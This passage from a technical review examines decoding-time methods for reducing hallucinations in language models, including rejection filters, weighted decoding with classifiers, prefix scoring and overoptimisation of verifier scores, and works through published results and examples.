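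The detector is only moderately good. On the FactualBio biographies, it reached an AUC of 0.73, against 0.66 for plain semantic entropy. Li and colleagues also replaced it with token entropy, a simpler measure, and still got 70.1% precision. This is surprising because *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a model's output probabilities and entropy could not reliably separate true from false claims in long answers. The results may differ because SHARS asks the generator direct questions. In free-running text, high entropy may only mean that several true statements could come next.

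When Li and colleagues turned off rewriting, so that one bad claim caused the whole sentence to be rejected, the share of prompts answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4%, while precision rose from 69.4% to 73.5%. With or without rewriting, the method takes roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding.

### What a filter can do with mostly false text

Suppose that a detector accepts 90% of true sentences and 20% of false ones. If a share q of the generator's sentences are true, the share of accepted sentences that are true is

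0.9q / (0.9q + 0.2(1 − q))

| True before filtering | Accepted | Average attempts per accepted sentence | True after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 1.4 | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 | 82% |
| 30% | 41% | 2.4 | 66% |
| 10% | 27% | 3.7 | 33% |

In every row, passing the detector multiplies the odds that a sentence is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. This makes text on a familiar subject fairly reliable, but on an obscure subject two out of three sentences that pass are still false. A reader who knows that the text was checked may also trust it more.

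When the generator can't produce a true sentence, each retry makes the system more likely to accept a false one, because every attempt has a 20% chance of acceptance. A system that gives up after five straight rejections will accept a false sentence 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and one that allows ten attempts will do so 89% of the time. A low limit rarely ends the search when the generator does well, since at q = 70% five straight rejections happen about 0.3% of the time.

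The SHARS results imply a weaker filter than this one. Going from 52.4% to 73.5% multiplies the odds by 2.5, and going to 78.4% multiplies them by 3.3, with the help of refusals and rewriting. If only 10% of claims on a subject are true, the same factors would raise that share to only 22% or 27%. These figures are guesses, because a detector's error rates may differ between subjects.

### Errors the generator repeats

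The 20% above is an average over all false sentences, but a detector based on disagreement is more likely to miss errors that the generator repeats consistently. If the generator wrongly answers 1816 every time the system asks when Frankenstein appeared, the entropy is 0, the best possible score. The true date, with an entropy of 0.50 in the earlier example, would look more doubtful.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the model repeats it across samples. They collected wrong answers that four open models gave to trivia and science questions, drew 15 more answers to each question, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. When errors varied between samples, semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUC was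 0.36 to 0.54, which is about the level of guessing or below it.

That collapse follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Their results on model size are more informative. As Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, varying errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore have a greater share of errors that sampling cannot reveal. Rejection raises that share further, because it removes the varying errors and lets the consistent ones through.

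Probing the generator's internal states helps somewhat. Tan and colleagues trained a probe for each model and tested it on a different collection of questions, where it scored 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second probe, on the internal states of another model reading the same answer, raised the scores to between 0.79 and 0.88. The second model helps because it seldom makes the same error consistently. Llama-3.1-70B did so on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Davidson and colleagues found a less encouraging overlap between GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though they counted shared failures of any kind.

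*Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) uses a second model to check text during generation. A small model writes a few tokens, and a larger model from the same family computes the probability it would have given each one. For each token, the system divides the large model's probability by the small model's. The score is a weighted sum of these ratios, with earlier tokens counting for more. If the small model gives a token 90% and the large model gives it 20%, the ratio is 0.22, which probably leads to rejection. After a rejection, the system tries the small model's most likely alternatives, extends the paths with the highest scores, and keeps the best.

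With Llama-3-8B as the small model and Llama-3-70B as the monitor, accuracy on trivia questions rose from 72.4% to 80.8%. On TruthfulQA, a combined score for truth and informativeness, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 42.4 to 46.1. A program marked a trivia answer correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so an answer that named several candidates could also pass. The main comparison leaves out the large model answering alone, which makes the size of the gain hard to judge. In a timing test with Llama-2, generation took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, while sampling eight answers and asking the model for the most consistent one took about 12 times as long.

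Maximising the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's can favour a token that both models rate as less likely. Suppose the small model gives its two leading tokens 90% and 10%, and the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The ratios are 0.67 and 4, so if the first falls below the threshold, the search will prefer the second. When both models give a wrong token a high probability, the ratio is near 1 and the error passes. Chang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the monitor cannot correct facts missing from its training data.

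### When every option is false

Monitoring Decoding has to keep one of its paths, however low their scores. HalluCana, developed at Amazon by Li, Dayanik and colleagues (*HALLUCANA*, 2024), can instead decline to continue. It applies small classifiers to a language model's internal states at two points. The first runs before the model generates any text and predicts from the prompt whether the answer will be accurate. If the predicted accuracy is too low, the system refuses to answer.

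The second runs only where the entropy of the next token is high, which usually marks a choice between different facts. After "King Charles was born in the Buckingham", the next word is obvious and a check would only add noise. Where entropy is high, the system takes the three most probable tokens, extends each greedily to eight tokens, and scores the state at the end. It rejects branches that score below a threshold and picks among the rest by combining the classifier's score with the generator's. If it rejects all three, it writes a full stop, which avoids the false ending but can leave a sentence fragment.

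Without the veto, the classifier could only shift weight between the three branches, which doesn't help when all three continuations are false. Average factual precision on the development prompts fell from 33.7% to 25.3%, slightly below plain beam search. Checking at every token raised precision slightly, to 36.4%, but the system answered only 16.4% of prompts, compared with 48.6% when it checked selectively.

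On 500 test biographies from Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, with FActScore as the judge, the results were as follows.

| Method | Average factual precision | Claims per answer | Prompts answered | Tokens processed per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 25.4% | 15.2 | 100% | 7.8 |
| Beam search | 29.9% | 11.7 | 94.2% | 53.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT filter | 32.6% | 15.3 | 66.9% | 298.5 |
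| HalluCana, check before writing | 30.3% | 15.1 | 71.7% | 7.9 |
| HalluCana, checks while writing | 30.9% | 14.0 | 75.4% | 51.6 |
| HalluCana, both | 36.0% | 14.4 | 56.3% | 47.1 |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 2.5 times in generation quality is measured on an index that Li, Dayanik and colleagues devised to combine precision, length and response rate. Precision itself rose by 10.6 points from 25%, and the system refused 44% of the prompts. If all the refused prompts would have produced biographies with no supported claims, refusing them would alone have raised average precision to 45%. Refusals could therefore explain the entire gain, which was not possible for SHARS. The checks made during generation beat beam search by only one point, and the system answered far fewer prompts with them. HalluCana needs little computation compared with SelfCheckGPT, but nearly two-thirds of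 its output is still unsupported. Starting from the same 25% precision, a detector that accepts 90% of true sentences and 20% of false ones would have left about 40% unsupported.

### Searching a tree of continuations

Choi and colleagues' KCTS examines many more continuations before choosing each token. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with a classifier that estimates whether the text so far agrees with a reference passage. For each new token, the system repeatedly follows the most promising branch of the tree to its end, adds the generator's most probable next tokens there, scores the resulting prefix, and passes the score back up the branch. After a fixed number of repetitions, it outputs the token whose branch it visited most often.

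To decide which branch is most promising, Choi and colleagues use

V/n + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where V is the sum of the scores found under a token, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to its parent, P the generator's probability for it, and c a constant. The first term is the average score so far. The second is larger for probable tokens with few visits. With c = 1 and N = 9, a token with an average score of 0.8, seven visits and a probability of 0.3 gets 0.91. One with an average of 0.6, two visits and a probability of 0.4 gets 1.0, so the search tries it next despite its lower average.

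Tree search normally generates each branch to the end before scoring it. KCTS avoids this by training its classifier to score prefixes, using a method called RIPA (reward inflection point approximation). Earlier methods labelled every token of a false sentence false, or cut the sentence at a random point and labelled the piece false. Given the sentence "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein, which first appeared in 1816 in London", a classifier trained this way might learn to score "Mary Shelley wrote" as false. RIPA labels each token true up to the first error, here "1816", and false from there on.

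Too little text had been labelled to show where a reply becomes false, so Choi and colleagues created their own. They cut a good reply at a random point, had a model finish it from the wrong reference passage at a high temperature, and labelled everything after the cut as false. The false labels therefore begin at the cut, although the first actual mistake may come a few words later. Labelling everything after an error as false also limits the search. Once a mistake has entered the prefix, every continuation should score near zero, so the search has little to guide it except the generator's own probabilities, and KCTS has no option to refuse.

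The tests used conversations in which the generator, Flan-T5 XL with three billion parameters, received the correct Wikipedia passage for its next reply. FUDGE in the table is an earlier weighted-decoding method. UniEval is a separate automatic judge. Three people also rated 100 replies on a three-point scale.

| System | Classifier's own score | UniEval groundedness | People's rating of groundedness |
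|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, unsteered | 88.75 | 75.70 | 1.95 |
| FUDGE | 94.54 | 83.53 | 2.19 |
| KCTS | 98.30 | 91.78 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT, unsteered | 95.82 | 96.15 | 2.62 |

KCTS scored higher than the model it steered on all three measures. It also beat ChatGPT on the classifier's own score, but did worse than ChatGPT on UniEval and in the human ratings. The comparison with ChatGPT shows that the classifier's score overrates text selected to maximise it. When replies that merely copied the passage are excluded, the raters' figures still favour KCTS over the unsteered model, at 2.24 against 1.81. Two of the three raters co-wrote the paper, which weakens the human evidence. On 50 news summaries, the same raters gave KCTS 2.97 for groundedness and the unsteered model 2.60.

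These gains are in faithfulness to the supplied passage, which was correct in the experiments. Choi and colleagues warn that if the passage were wrong, the method would probably reproduce its errors. The method also has to run the generator and the classifier once per simulation for every token.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

KCTS and SHARS are both partly motivated by the idea that errors snowball. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that a model cannot reliably answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation. When asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered that it doesn't. Overall, GPT-4 identified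 87% of such false claims when shown them in isolation, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

This is a good case for intervening early. The false factorisation exists only because of the first word, and a separate check could have caught it. However, Zhang and colleagues designed the experiment's questions to produce the effect, and only conjectured that it extends to open-ended writing.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones in GPT-4o's biographies. They altered the facts in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from both the original and the altered version. The alteration lowered the first sentence's factual precision from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision over everything after the first sentence was slightly higher with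 the false opening (91.2% against 90.8%). In unaltered biographies, an unsupported claim was slightly more likely to be followed immediately by another (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect vanished further on.

The two results are compatible because a factorisation given to justify an answer has to fit that answer, whereas an actor's films do not depend on his birthday. Rejecting an early error should therefore prevent later ones in an argument or calculation, but do little in a list of separate facts. SHARS was tested mainly on biographies, so its gains there probably came more from filtering and replacement than from preventing later errors, although its generator was a different model. Deleting the same sentences after the answer was complete, and comparing the two versions, would show how much the timing contributes.

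KCTS offers some contrary evidence. When Choi and colleagues steered only the first five tokens of a reply and let the generator finish without steering, UniEval's groundedness score rose from 75.7 to 85.9, well over half of the full method's gain. Part of this gain may come from the five tokens themselves. A reply that starts on the subject of the reference passage is also likely to stay on it, which is not quite the same as preventing an error from spreading.

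In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, precision fell as answers got longer, from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. They attribute most of this to the model running out of facts it has learned well, because precision fell faster when GPT-4o kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. This creates a separate problem for a method like SHARS. After each rejected sentence, the generator moves on to something else, probably something it has learned less well, so the share of true candidates shrinks as the answer grows. A filter that is 91% right in the opening lines may be much less reliable by the end, even with the same detector and threshold.

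## Adjusting the probability of each next token

At every step, weighted decoding lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to a false text, so the system writes a single answer and doesn't go back over it. Sentence-level rejection, by contrast, can remove a false sentence only after the generator has written it.

### Bayes' rule for one token

Let c be the event that the finished text is factual. After the prompt x and the prefix y, the generator gives each possible next token v a probability p(v | x, y). The system needs a different number, the probability of v given that the text will turn out to be factual. By Bayes' rule this is

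P(v | x, y, c) = p(v | x, y) · P(c | x, y, v) / P(c | x, y)

The denominator is the same for every v, so the system can ignore it and rescale at the end. It multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate that a text continuing with that token will end up factual. Most systems also raise the estimate to the power β, the steering strength:

new probability ∝ p(v | x, y) · P(c | x, y, v)^β

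In the Frankenstein example, the generator has written "It first appeared in 18" and is about to complete the year. Suppose the classifier's earlier scores are now probabilities.

| Next token | Generator | Classifier | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 18 | 40% | 90% | 48% | 70% | 87% |
| 31 | 11% | 50% | 11% | 11% | 7% |

With β = 1 and a perfect classifier, the method is exact. Each step's denominator cancels the classifier's estimate from the previous step, so the product over the whole text is p(y|x) · P(c | x, y) / P(c | x), where y is now the finished answer. This is the tilted distribution from the first section, with the classifier's log probability as the score.

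The cancellation fails when the classifier's weight, β, is not 1. Suppose that the generator finds tokens A and B equally likely. Every text that continues from A has a 50% chance of being factual, while half the texts that continue from B are certainly factual and half are certainly false. The classifier gives both tokens 50%, so weighted decoding treats them alike at any β. The tilted distribution with β = 2 squares each finished text's probability of being factual before averaging. This gives 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, so B becomes twice as likely. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) omits the weight because it departs from Bayes' rule, but most later systems include one.

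The classifier's estimate must apply to the finished text, averaged over all the endings the generator might write. In the example, the prefix contains nothing false before the last two digits of the year, but its correct score is only 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.5, or about 51%, because the generator has about an even chance of getting the year wrong.

### Steering topic and tone

Researchers first developed these methods for properties that are easier to recognise than accuracy. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 towards chosen topics and sentiments by changing its internal states. Their method, PPLM, is classifier guidance but not weighted decoding. Before each token, it computes the small change to GPT-2's stored representation of the prefix that would most increase the classifier's probability for the chosen topic or sentiment,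 makes that change, and repeats this three to ten times. GPT-2 then computes its next-token probabilities from the altered state.

PPLM needs access to the generator's internals, and changing them to raise the classifier's probability may not produce sensible text. Dathathri and colleagues warned that unchecked updates soon produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so they penalized drift from the original probabilities and mixed those probabilities back in before choosing each token.

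FUDGE needs only the generator's logits. Yang and Klein trained a classifier on every prefix of each training text, labelled by whether the finished text had the desired property. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete a Shakespeare couplet with a second line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. The unsteered model never succeeded. A version they retrained for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, with some loss of fluency. When one line had to rhyme with "fear" and had three syllables left, the system wrote "pretty" and then "clear". "Pretty" scored well because it made a good ending likely, even though the words so far gave no reason to prefer it.

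The couplets suit the method because a program can check metre and rhyme. Yang and Klein generated ten million samples from GPT-2 and labelled them automatically, so their classifier learned how texts by that generator tend to end. Labelling ten million texts for factual accuracy would require fact-checking each one, and another generator would need a new set of checked texts because its knowledge has different gaps.

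*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) replaces the classifier's probability with a reward ρ between 0 and 1 and adds β · ρ to each token's logit, as in the weighted-decoding example in the first section. At β = 2, the reward can therefore change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. Bayes' rule has no such limit, so a token loses almost all its probability if the classifier rates it almost certain to lead to a false text, however high its probability was under the generator.

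Their reward model also learned from every prefix, with later prefixes counting for more. In a text of 20 tokens, the error on the complete text counts 20 times as much as the error on the first token. The model reads from left to right, so it can reuse its computation on the prefix and process only the new token for each candidate. Deng and Raffel estimated that decoding with a small reward model took 3.4 times as much computation for GPT-2 Large but only 3% more for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They tested the reward model on toxicity and sentiment, which a small model can often recognise from the wording. A wrong date looks like a right one, so a factuality classifier must have learned the fact or read a source, and is unlikely to need so little computation.

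### Descriptions of structured data

Faithfulness to a short source is an easier target. *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation* (Lango and Dušek, 2023) steers a model that turns database records into sentences. One record lists the length of a ship, the A-Rosa Luna, as 125,800 millimetres, along with the maker of its engine. A second model, the critic, reads the record and the prefix and estimates whether they match. The system combines the two models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, with β = 0.25 on the main collection, WebNLG, and β = 1 on a collection of dialogues, OpenDialKG. To save time, it runs the critic on only the five most probable tokens.

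Lango and Dušek trained the critic on prefixes of human-written descriptions, all labeled correct, and on incorrect prefixes that they produced in five ways. Five language-processing specialists then marked 100 outputs from each system without knowing which system had produced them. A major hallucination is a claim that the record does not support. The other columns give an entailment score, computed automatically on the full test sets and not used for steering.

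| Source of the critic's incorrect examples | Major hallucinations (people) | Entailment, WebNLG | Entailment, OpenDialKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 0.841 | 0.748 |
| Random tokens | 30% | 0.855 | 0.796 |
| Random tokens and sentences | 29% | 0.868 | 0.754 |
| Likely tokens from a general language model | 29% | 0.859 | 0.713 |
| Likely tokens from the generator | 37% | 0.834 | 0.739 |
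| Whole descriptions by the generator | 37% | 0.839 | 0.712 |

The best three critics removed about a quarter of the major hallucinations on WebNLG. With 100 outputs per system, a fall of ten points could still be chance, since its standard error is about seven points if the samples are treated as independent. A real effect is more likely because the second critic's entailment score showed a statistically significant rise, and the first critic's gain was larger on more complicated records, reaching 20 points on those with five or more facts. The first critic's omissions also fell, from 25% to 20%, so its gain did not come from leaving things out. Minor hallucinations, mostly misspelt names, hardly changed.

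Random errors made better training material than the generator's own, probably because a random token is nearly always a real mistake, whereas the generator's wording can differ from the human's and still be correct. For example, a human wrote that the ship A-Rosa Luna "is 125.8 metres in length", and the generator wrote that it "is 125.8m long". The training procedure compares the two texts and labels everything in the generator's from the first difference onwards as incorrect. It therefore trained the critic to treat "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m" as wrong, although the record supports it.

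A critic's accuracy on held-out examples did not predict how well it prevented hallucinations. The critic trained on a general language model's tokens classified 93.1% of its examples correctly, but 29% of the outputs it steered still had major hallucinations. For the critic trained on the generator's whole descriptions, the figures were 92.9% and 37%. On the dialogues, even the first critic lowered the entailment score.

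Lango and Dušek also found that the critic was unreliable on the first few tokens. They gradually increased its weight, from 20% of the full value on the first token to the full value from the fifth token onward. This improved results for almost every critic.

### Judging unfinished text

An unfinished sentence often makes no claim that can be judged true or false. "Mary Shelley did not write" becomes true if the next word is "Dracula" and false if it is "Frankenstein". A classifier trained on complete texts was not trained to score such fragments, so its score may mean very little.

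Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, put this formally for reward models trained on comparisons of complete texts. They proved that such training can leave the scores of prefixes completely arbitrary. The score of a text can be written as a sum of contributions from its tokens, but training constrains only the total. If a three-token text should score 6, all of these fit equally well:

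| Contributions of the three tokens | Score after one token | After two | Complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 10, −10, 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If a reward model scores every text in the second pattern, weighted decoding leaves the generator unsteered until the last token. The third pattern would push the generator strongly towards a first token for no good reason. The argument doesn't depend on the reward measuring preference, so it also applies to a factuality classifier trained only on finished texts.

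The theorem shows that arbitrary scores for fragments are possible, but a trained network might still score fragments sensibly. In a small test by Rashid and colleagues, two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices on 80% of complete pairs, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut off after a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. The test used 40 pairs, about ten at each length, so these percentages are very rough.

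In a larger test, reported in *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot replies with a known winner and had reward models score only the openings. The winner's opening got the higher score 57% of the time after five tokens and 60% after 50, when guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stood in for human judges, their preferences after five tokens matched the final winner less than 45% of the time. These results are hard to interpret because many of the openings probably contained too little information for any judge to do well.

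Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) measured this problem directly for faithfulness in *PrefixNLI*. They took summaries in which people had marked unsupported passages, cut them off at different points, and counted a prefix as unfaithful once it included the first unsupported passage. They scored each classifier by F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. On prefixes covering less than a third of a sentence, an entailment model trained on complete texts scored 4.9 out of 100, and further training on prefixes raised this to 27.0. Over all lengths, the further training raised the score from 27.5 to 47.6 on one collection and from 69.8 to 78.1 on another, where the errors were single edits to otherwise faithful summaries.

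#### Possible and probable endings

Harary and colleagues define a prefix as faithful if some sensible ending would make the whole text faithful. Lango and Dušek's critic likewise scores a prefix on the assumption that the rest of the text will be faithful. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the generator will finish truthfully, which can be far lower. For example, "The first edition of Frankenstein had a print run of" has a true ending, so it counts as faithful under Harary and colleagues' definition. But if the generator is unlikely to produce the right number, the prefix should get a low score, and the system should steer towards a different sentence. A classifier that checks only whether a true ending exists won't penalize the sentence until the number itself, when every candidate may be false.

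*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives each prefix the score of its best possible completion. For factual accuracy, this is close to the definition in *PrefixNLI*, since almost any prefix without an error has some true completion. This score has the same weakness when the generator is unlikely to produce that completion.

The distinction also affects how to judge lookahead, in which Wan and colleagues complete a draft before scoring it. Harary and colleagues object that the only error may be in the draft's ending, so the system penalises a prefix that is still faithful. Under Bayes' rule, some penalty is correct because the draft is evidence of how the generator is likely to continue. The objection is still reasonable because Wan and colleagues used a single greedy draft per token, which is a poor estimate of the average over all endings.

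#### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues proposed training the reward model on prefixes, giving each the label of its finished text. They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that one leads to a better finished text than the other. This is close to what Bayes' rule requires, except that the endings come from the training data instead of the generator. The result also bears on the labelling methods of the previous section. Labelling "Mary Shelley wrote" as false because of a later error in one text is harmless if thousands of texts start that way, since the labels average out. With few examples, such labels are mostly noise, a problem that the KCTS labels largely avoid.

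Even a perfectly trained prefix model does not reproduce the tilted distribution over finished texts. Rashid and colleagues show that its next-token probabilities are a ratio of two different distributions, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes one token shorter. Computing the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible ending.

In their experiments, a separate reward model graded the results. The table shows its average scores.

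| Method | Summaries of Reddit posts | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Steered, reward model trained on finished texts | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Steered, reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The scores measure preference rather than accuracy. Training on prefixes clearly improved them for summaries but helped much less elsewhere, and the difference in dialogue was not statistically significant. Reranking, which scores only complete outputs, did far better on the last two tasks.

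Harary and colleagues report that their prefix-trained classifier made a three-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries as faithful as those of an eight-billion-parameter one, at the same speed and with half the memory. It also raised the larger model's faithfulness by 5.5 points. This is the best evidence that the repair works for factuality, although the classifier still misses most errors near the start of a sentence.

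### LettucePrevent: a rule for numbers

One way to avoid the prefix problem is to check only for errors visible in the token itself. Beccard's TU Wien thesis, *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), tests both a simple rule for numbers and a neural detector for errors in general. The generators worked from documents supplied with the prompt, so the target was faithfulness to them. Beccard's shorter *LettucePrevent* (2026) describes the system of that name.

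At each step, LettucePrevent takes the generator's most probable tokens, checks each one against the supplied text, and subtracts a large penalty from the logit of any token that fails. The generator then chooses the next token using the adjusted probabilities. If the most probable token's probability exceeds a set threshold, the system skips the check to save time.

The number rule rejects any string of digits that doesn't appear in the source. It has no trained parameters. Beccard ran it on 942 summarisation prompts, with these results:

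| Generator | Unsupported digit-form numbers, unsteered | With the rule | Reduction | Added runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 | 66.2% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 157 | 22 | 86.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 71 | 25 | 64.8% | 5.8% |

The table leaves out numbers written as words. When Beccard counted those too, the reduction was only 51.9% for Qwen and 64.8% for Mistral, with Llama-2 in between. The rule doesn't detect number words, so a generator blocked from writing an unsupported "29" can still write "twenty-nine".

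It is unclear how much of this gap comes from switching. If Mistral wrote no unsupported word-form numbers before steering, the percentages imply that it wrote about 33 afterwards. If the rule had no effect on such numbers, Mistral must have written about 51 both before and after. *LettucePrevent* says that "some models fall back on" word-form numbers, which suggests at least some switching. In either case, counting only digits overstates the improvement, because digits are what the rule suppresses.

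The rule also blocks correct numbers. In an example source from *LettucePrevent*, a company's revenue was 2,400 million in 2021 and 3,100 million in 2022. Revenue grew by 29%, but "29" isn't in the source, so the rule penalises it as it would an invented figure. It would accept the false claim "3100 million in 2021" because those digits are in the source. The rule therefore suits summaries that copy figures but does badly when the reader wants a calculation.

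About two dozen digit-form errors survived for each generator, although the rule should have prevented them all. *LettucePrevent* suggests that beam search is the most plausible cause. With four prefixes in the beam, a token penalised on one path could return through another. The errors could also have arisen because the system checks only the most probable tokens, so when it penalises those, an unchecked token can overtake them. Another possible cause is that a number can end too early. If the source contains 3100, the rule accepts "31" as the start of that number, but if the next token is a full stop, the text contains an unsupported 31 and the rule has no further digit to reject.

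### LettucePrevent: a neural detector

For other errors, Beccard trained a 68-million-parameter detector that reads from left to right, so its prediction for a token never depends on later words. A single pass over a finished answer therefore trains it on every prefix. However, some tokens may be labeled unsupported only because of later words, since the labels come from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked errors in complete answers.

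The detector reached an F1 of 0.39 when classifying tokens as they arrived. LettuceDetect, an older detector built for finished answers, reached 0.36 and took longer. The new detector caught at most 44.1% of the unsupported tokens. If that figure and the F1 describe the same setting, only about 35% of the tokens it flagged were unsupported, so it penalised roughly two supported tokens for every unsupported one.

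Beccard tested it on 450 prompts, using each generator's best settings from earlier runs. LettuceDetect counted the unsupported passages, or spans, in the finished answers.

| Generator | Decoding | Detector skipped above | Flagged spans, unsteered | Steered | Change | Added runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Greedy | 99% | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% (p = 0.069) | 102% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | Beam of 4 | 80% | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% (p = 0.362) | 144% |
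| Llama-2 7B | Beam of 4 | Never skipped | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% (p < 0.001) | 742% |

Only the result for Llama-2 is statistically significant. Even with steering, Llama-2 had more flagged spans than Qwen had without it, and the detector added an average of 72 seconds per text.

*LettucePrevent* attributes the difference mainly to tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The detector was trained on text divided by Llama 3.1's tokenizer. If that tokenizer splits 1818 into "181" and "8" while the generator's splits it into "18" and "18", the detector has to classify a fragment that wasn't in its training data. Yang and Klein avoided this problem by requiring the classifier and the generator to share a tokenizer.

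The experiment doesn't support that explanation very well. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have different tokenizers, with vocabularies of 32,000 and about 128,000 tokens, but Mistral 7B's tokenizer is much more like Llama 2's, and Mistral showed no improvement. A simpler possible explanation is that the detector ran at every step only for Llama 2. With Mistral, the system skipped the check whenever the most likely token had a probability above 80%, so it never checked Mistral's confident errors. Running all three generators with no skipping and the same decoding method would help separate the two explanations.

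Beam search cannot explain the difference between Mistral and Llama-2, since both used it, but it may have weakened the penalties for both, as it apparently did for numbers. Runtime matters indirectly, because checking every token takes so long that users will want to skip some checks, and the only run with a clear benefit skipped none.

The result is also uncertain because the judge was another automatic detector from the same family. It took no part in the steering, but two related detectors may make some of the same mistakes, and steering by one would then remove text that the other wrongly flags. On complete RAGTruth answers, LettuceDetect's *Benchmarks* reports an F1 of 76.8% for the base version at deciding whether an answer contains any hallucination, which is much easier than counting the spans. The judge also found more errors in Llama-2's answers than in Mistral's, the reverse of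 the order in RAGTruth's human labels. *LettucePrevent* acknowledges that this may reflect the judge more than the generators. If the judge flags too much of Llama-2's ordinary wording, part of the 26.6% fall may come from fewer false alarms.

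## Why stronger selection can make answers worse

Every method described so far has a setting for how hard it steers, such as the number of candidates in reranking or the weight β in weighted decoding. A higher setting raises the proxy score almost by construction, but it raises accuracy only while the highest-scoring answers are also the true ones. Overoptimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, means selecting so hard that real quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising.

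### Three answers to one question

Suppose a generator gives one of three answers to a question. A is true. B is false, and the verifier detects the error. C is also false, but the verifier misses the error and scores C above A.

| Answer | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B (false, caught) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C (false, missed) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

By the usual standard this verifier is good. A random true answer outscores a random false one 90% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.90. The tilted distribution multiplies each probability by exp(β · score) and rescales:

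| β | A (true) | B | C | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 72% | 3% | 25% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.93 |

Steering works at β = 5, where B has lost 42 percentage points, with 22 going to A and 20 to C. With B almost gone, stronger steering can only move probability from A to C. A's share grows while the mean score is below A's score of 0.70 and shrinks once the mean exceeds it, at about β = 3.6, when A has 74%. Beyond about β = 9, A, the true answer, is less likely than it was without steering. The mean score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop increasing β.

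Best-of-n shows the same pattern. The system returns C whenever the pool contains it, and returns B only when all n answers are B. Otherwise it returns the true answer, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ.

| n | Chance of the true answer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.72 |
| 14 | 49% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.93 |

C makes up one in 20 of the generator's answers, so it soon appears as the pool grows. A rarer mistake usually appears only in a larger pool. If a misjudged answer occurs once in 1,000 samples, the chance that a pool of n candidates contains it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 candidates, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. If it outscores everything else, these are also the chances that the system returns it. Ordinary testing can easily miss such an answer, because a trial of the verifier on 300 unselected answers has about a 74% chance of not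 including it.

### How far best-of-n can move the output

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output of best-of-n and the generator's own output is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

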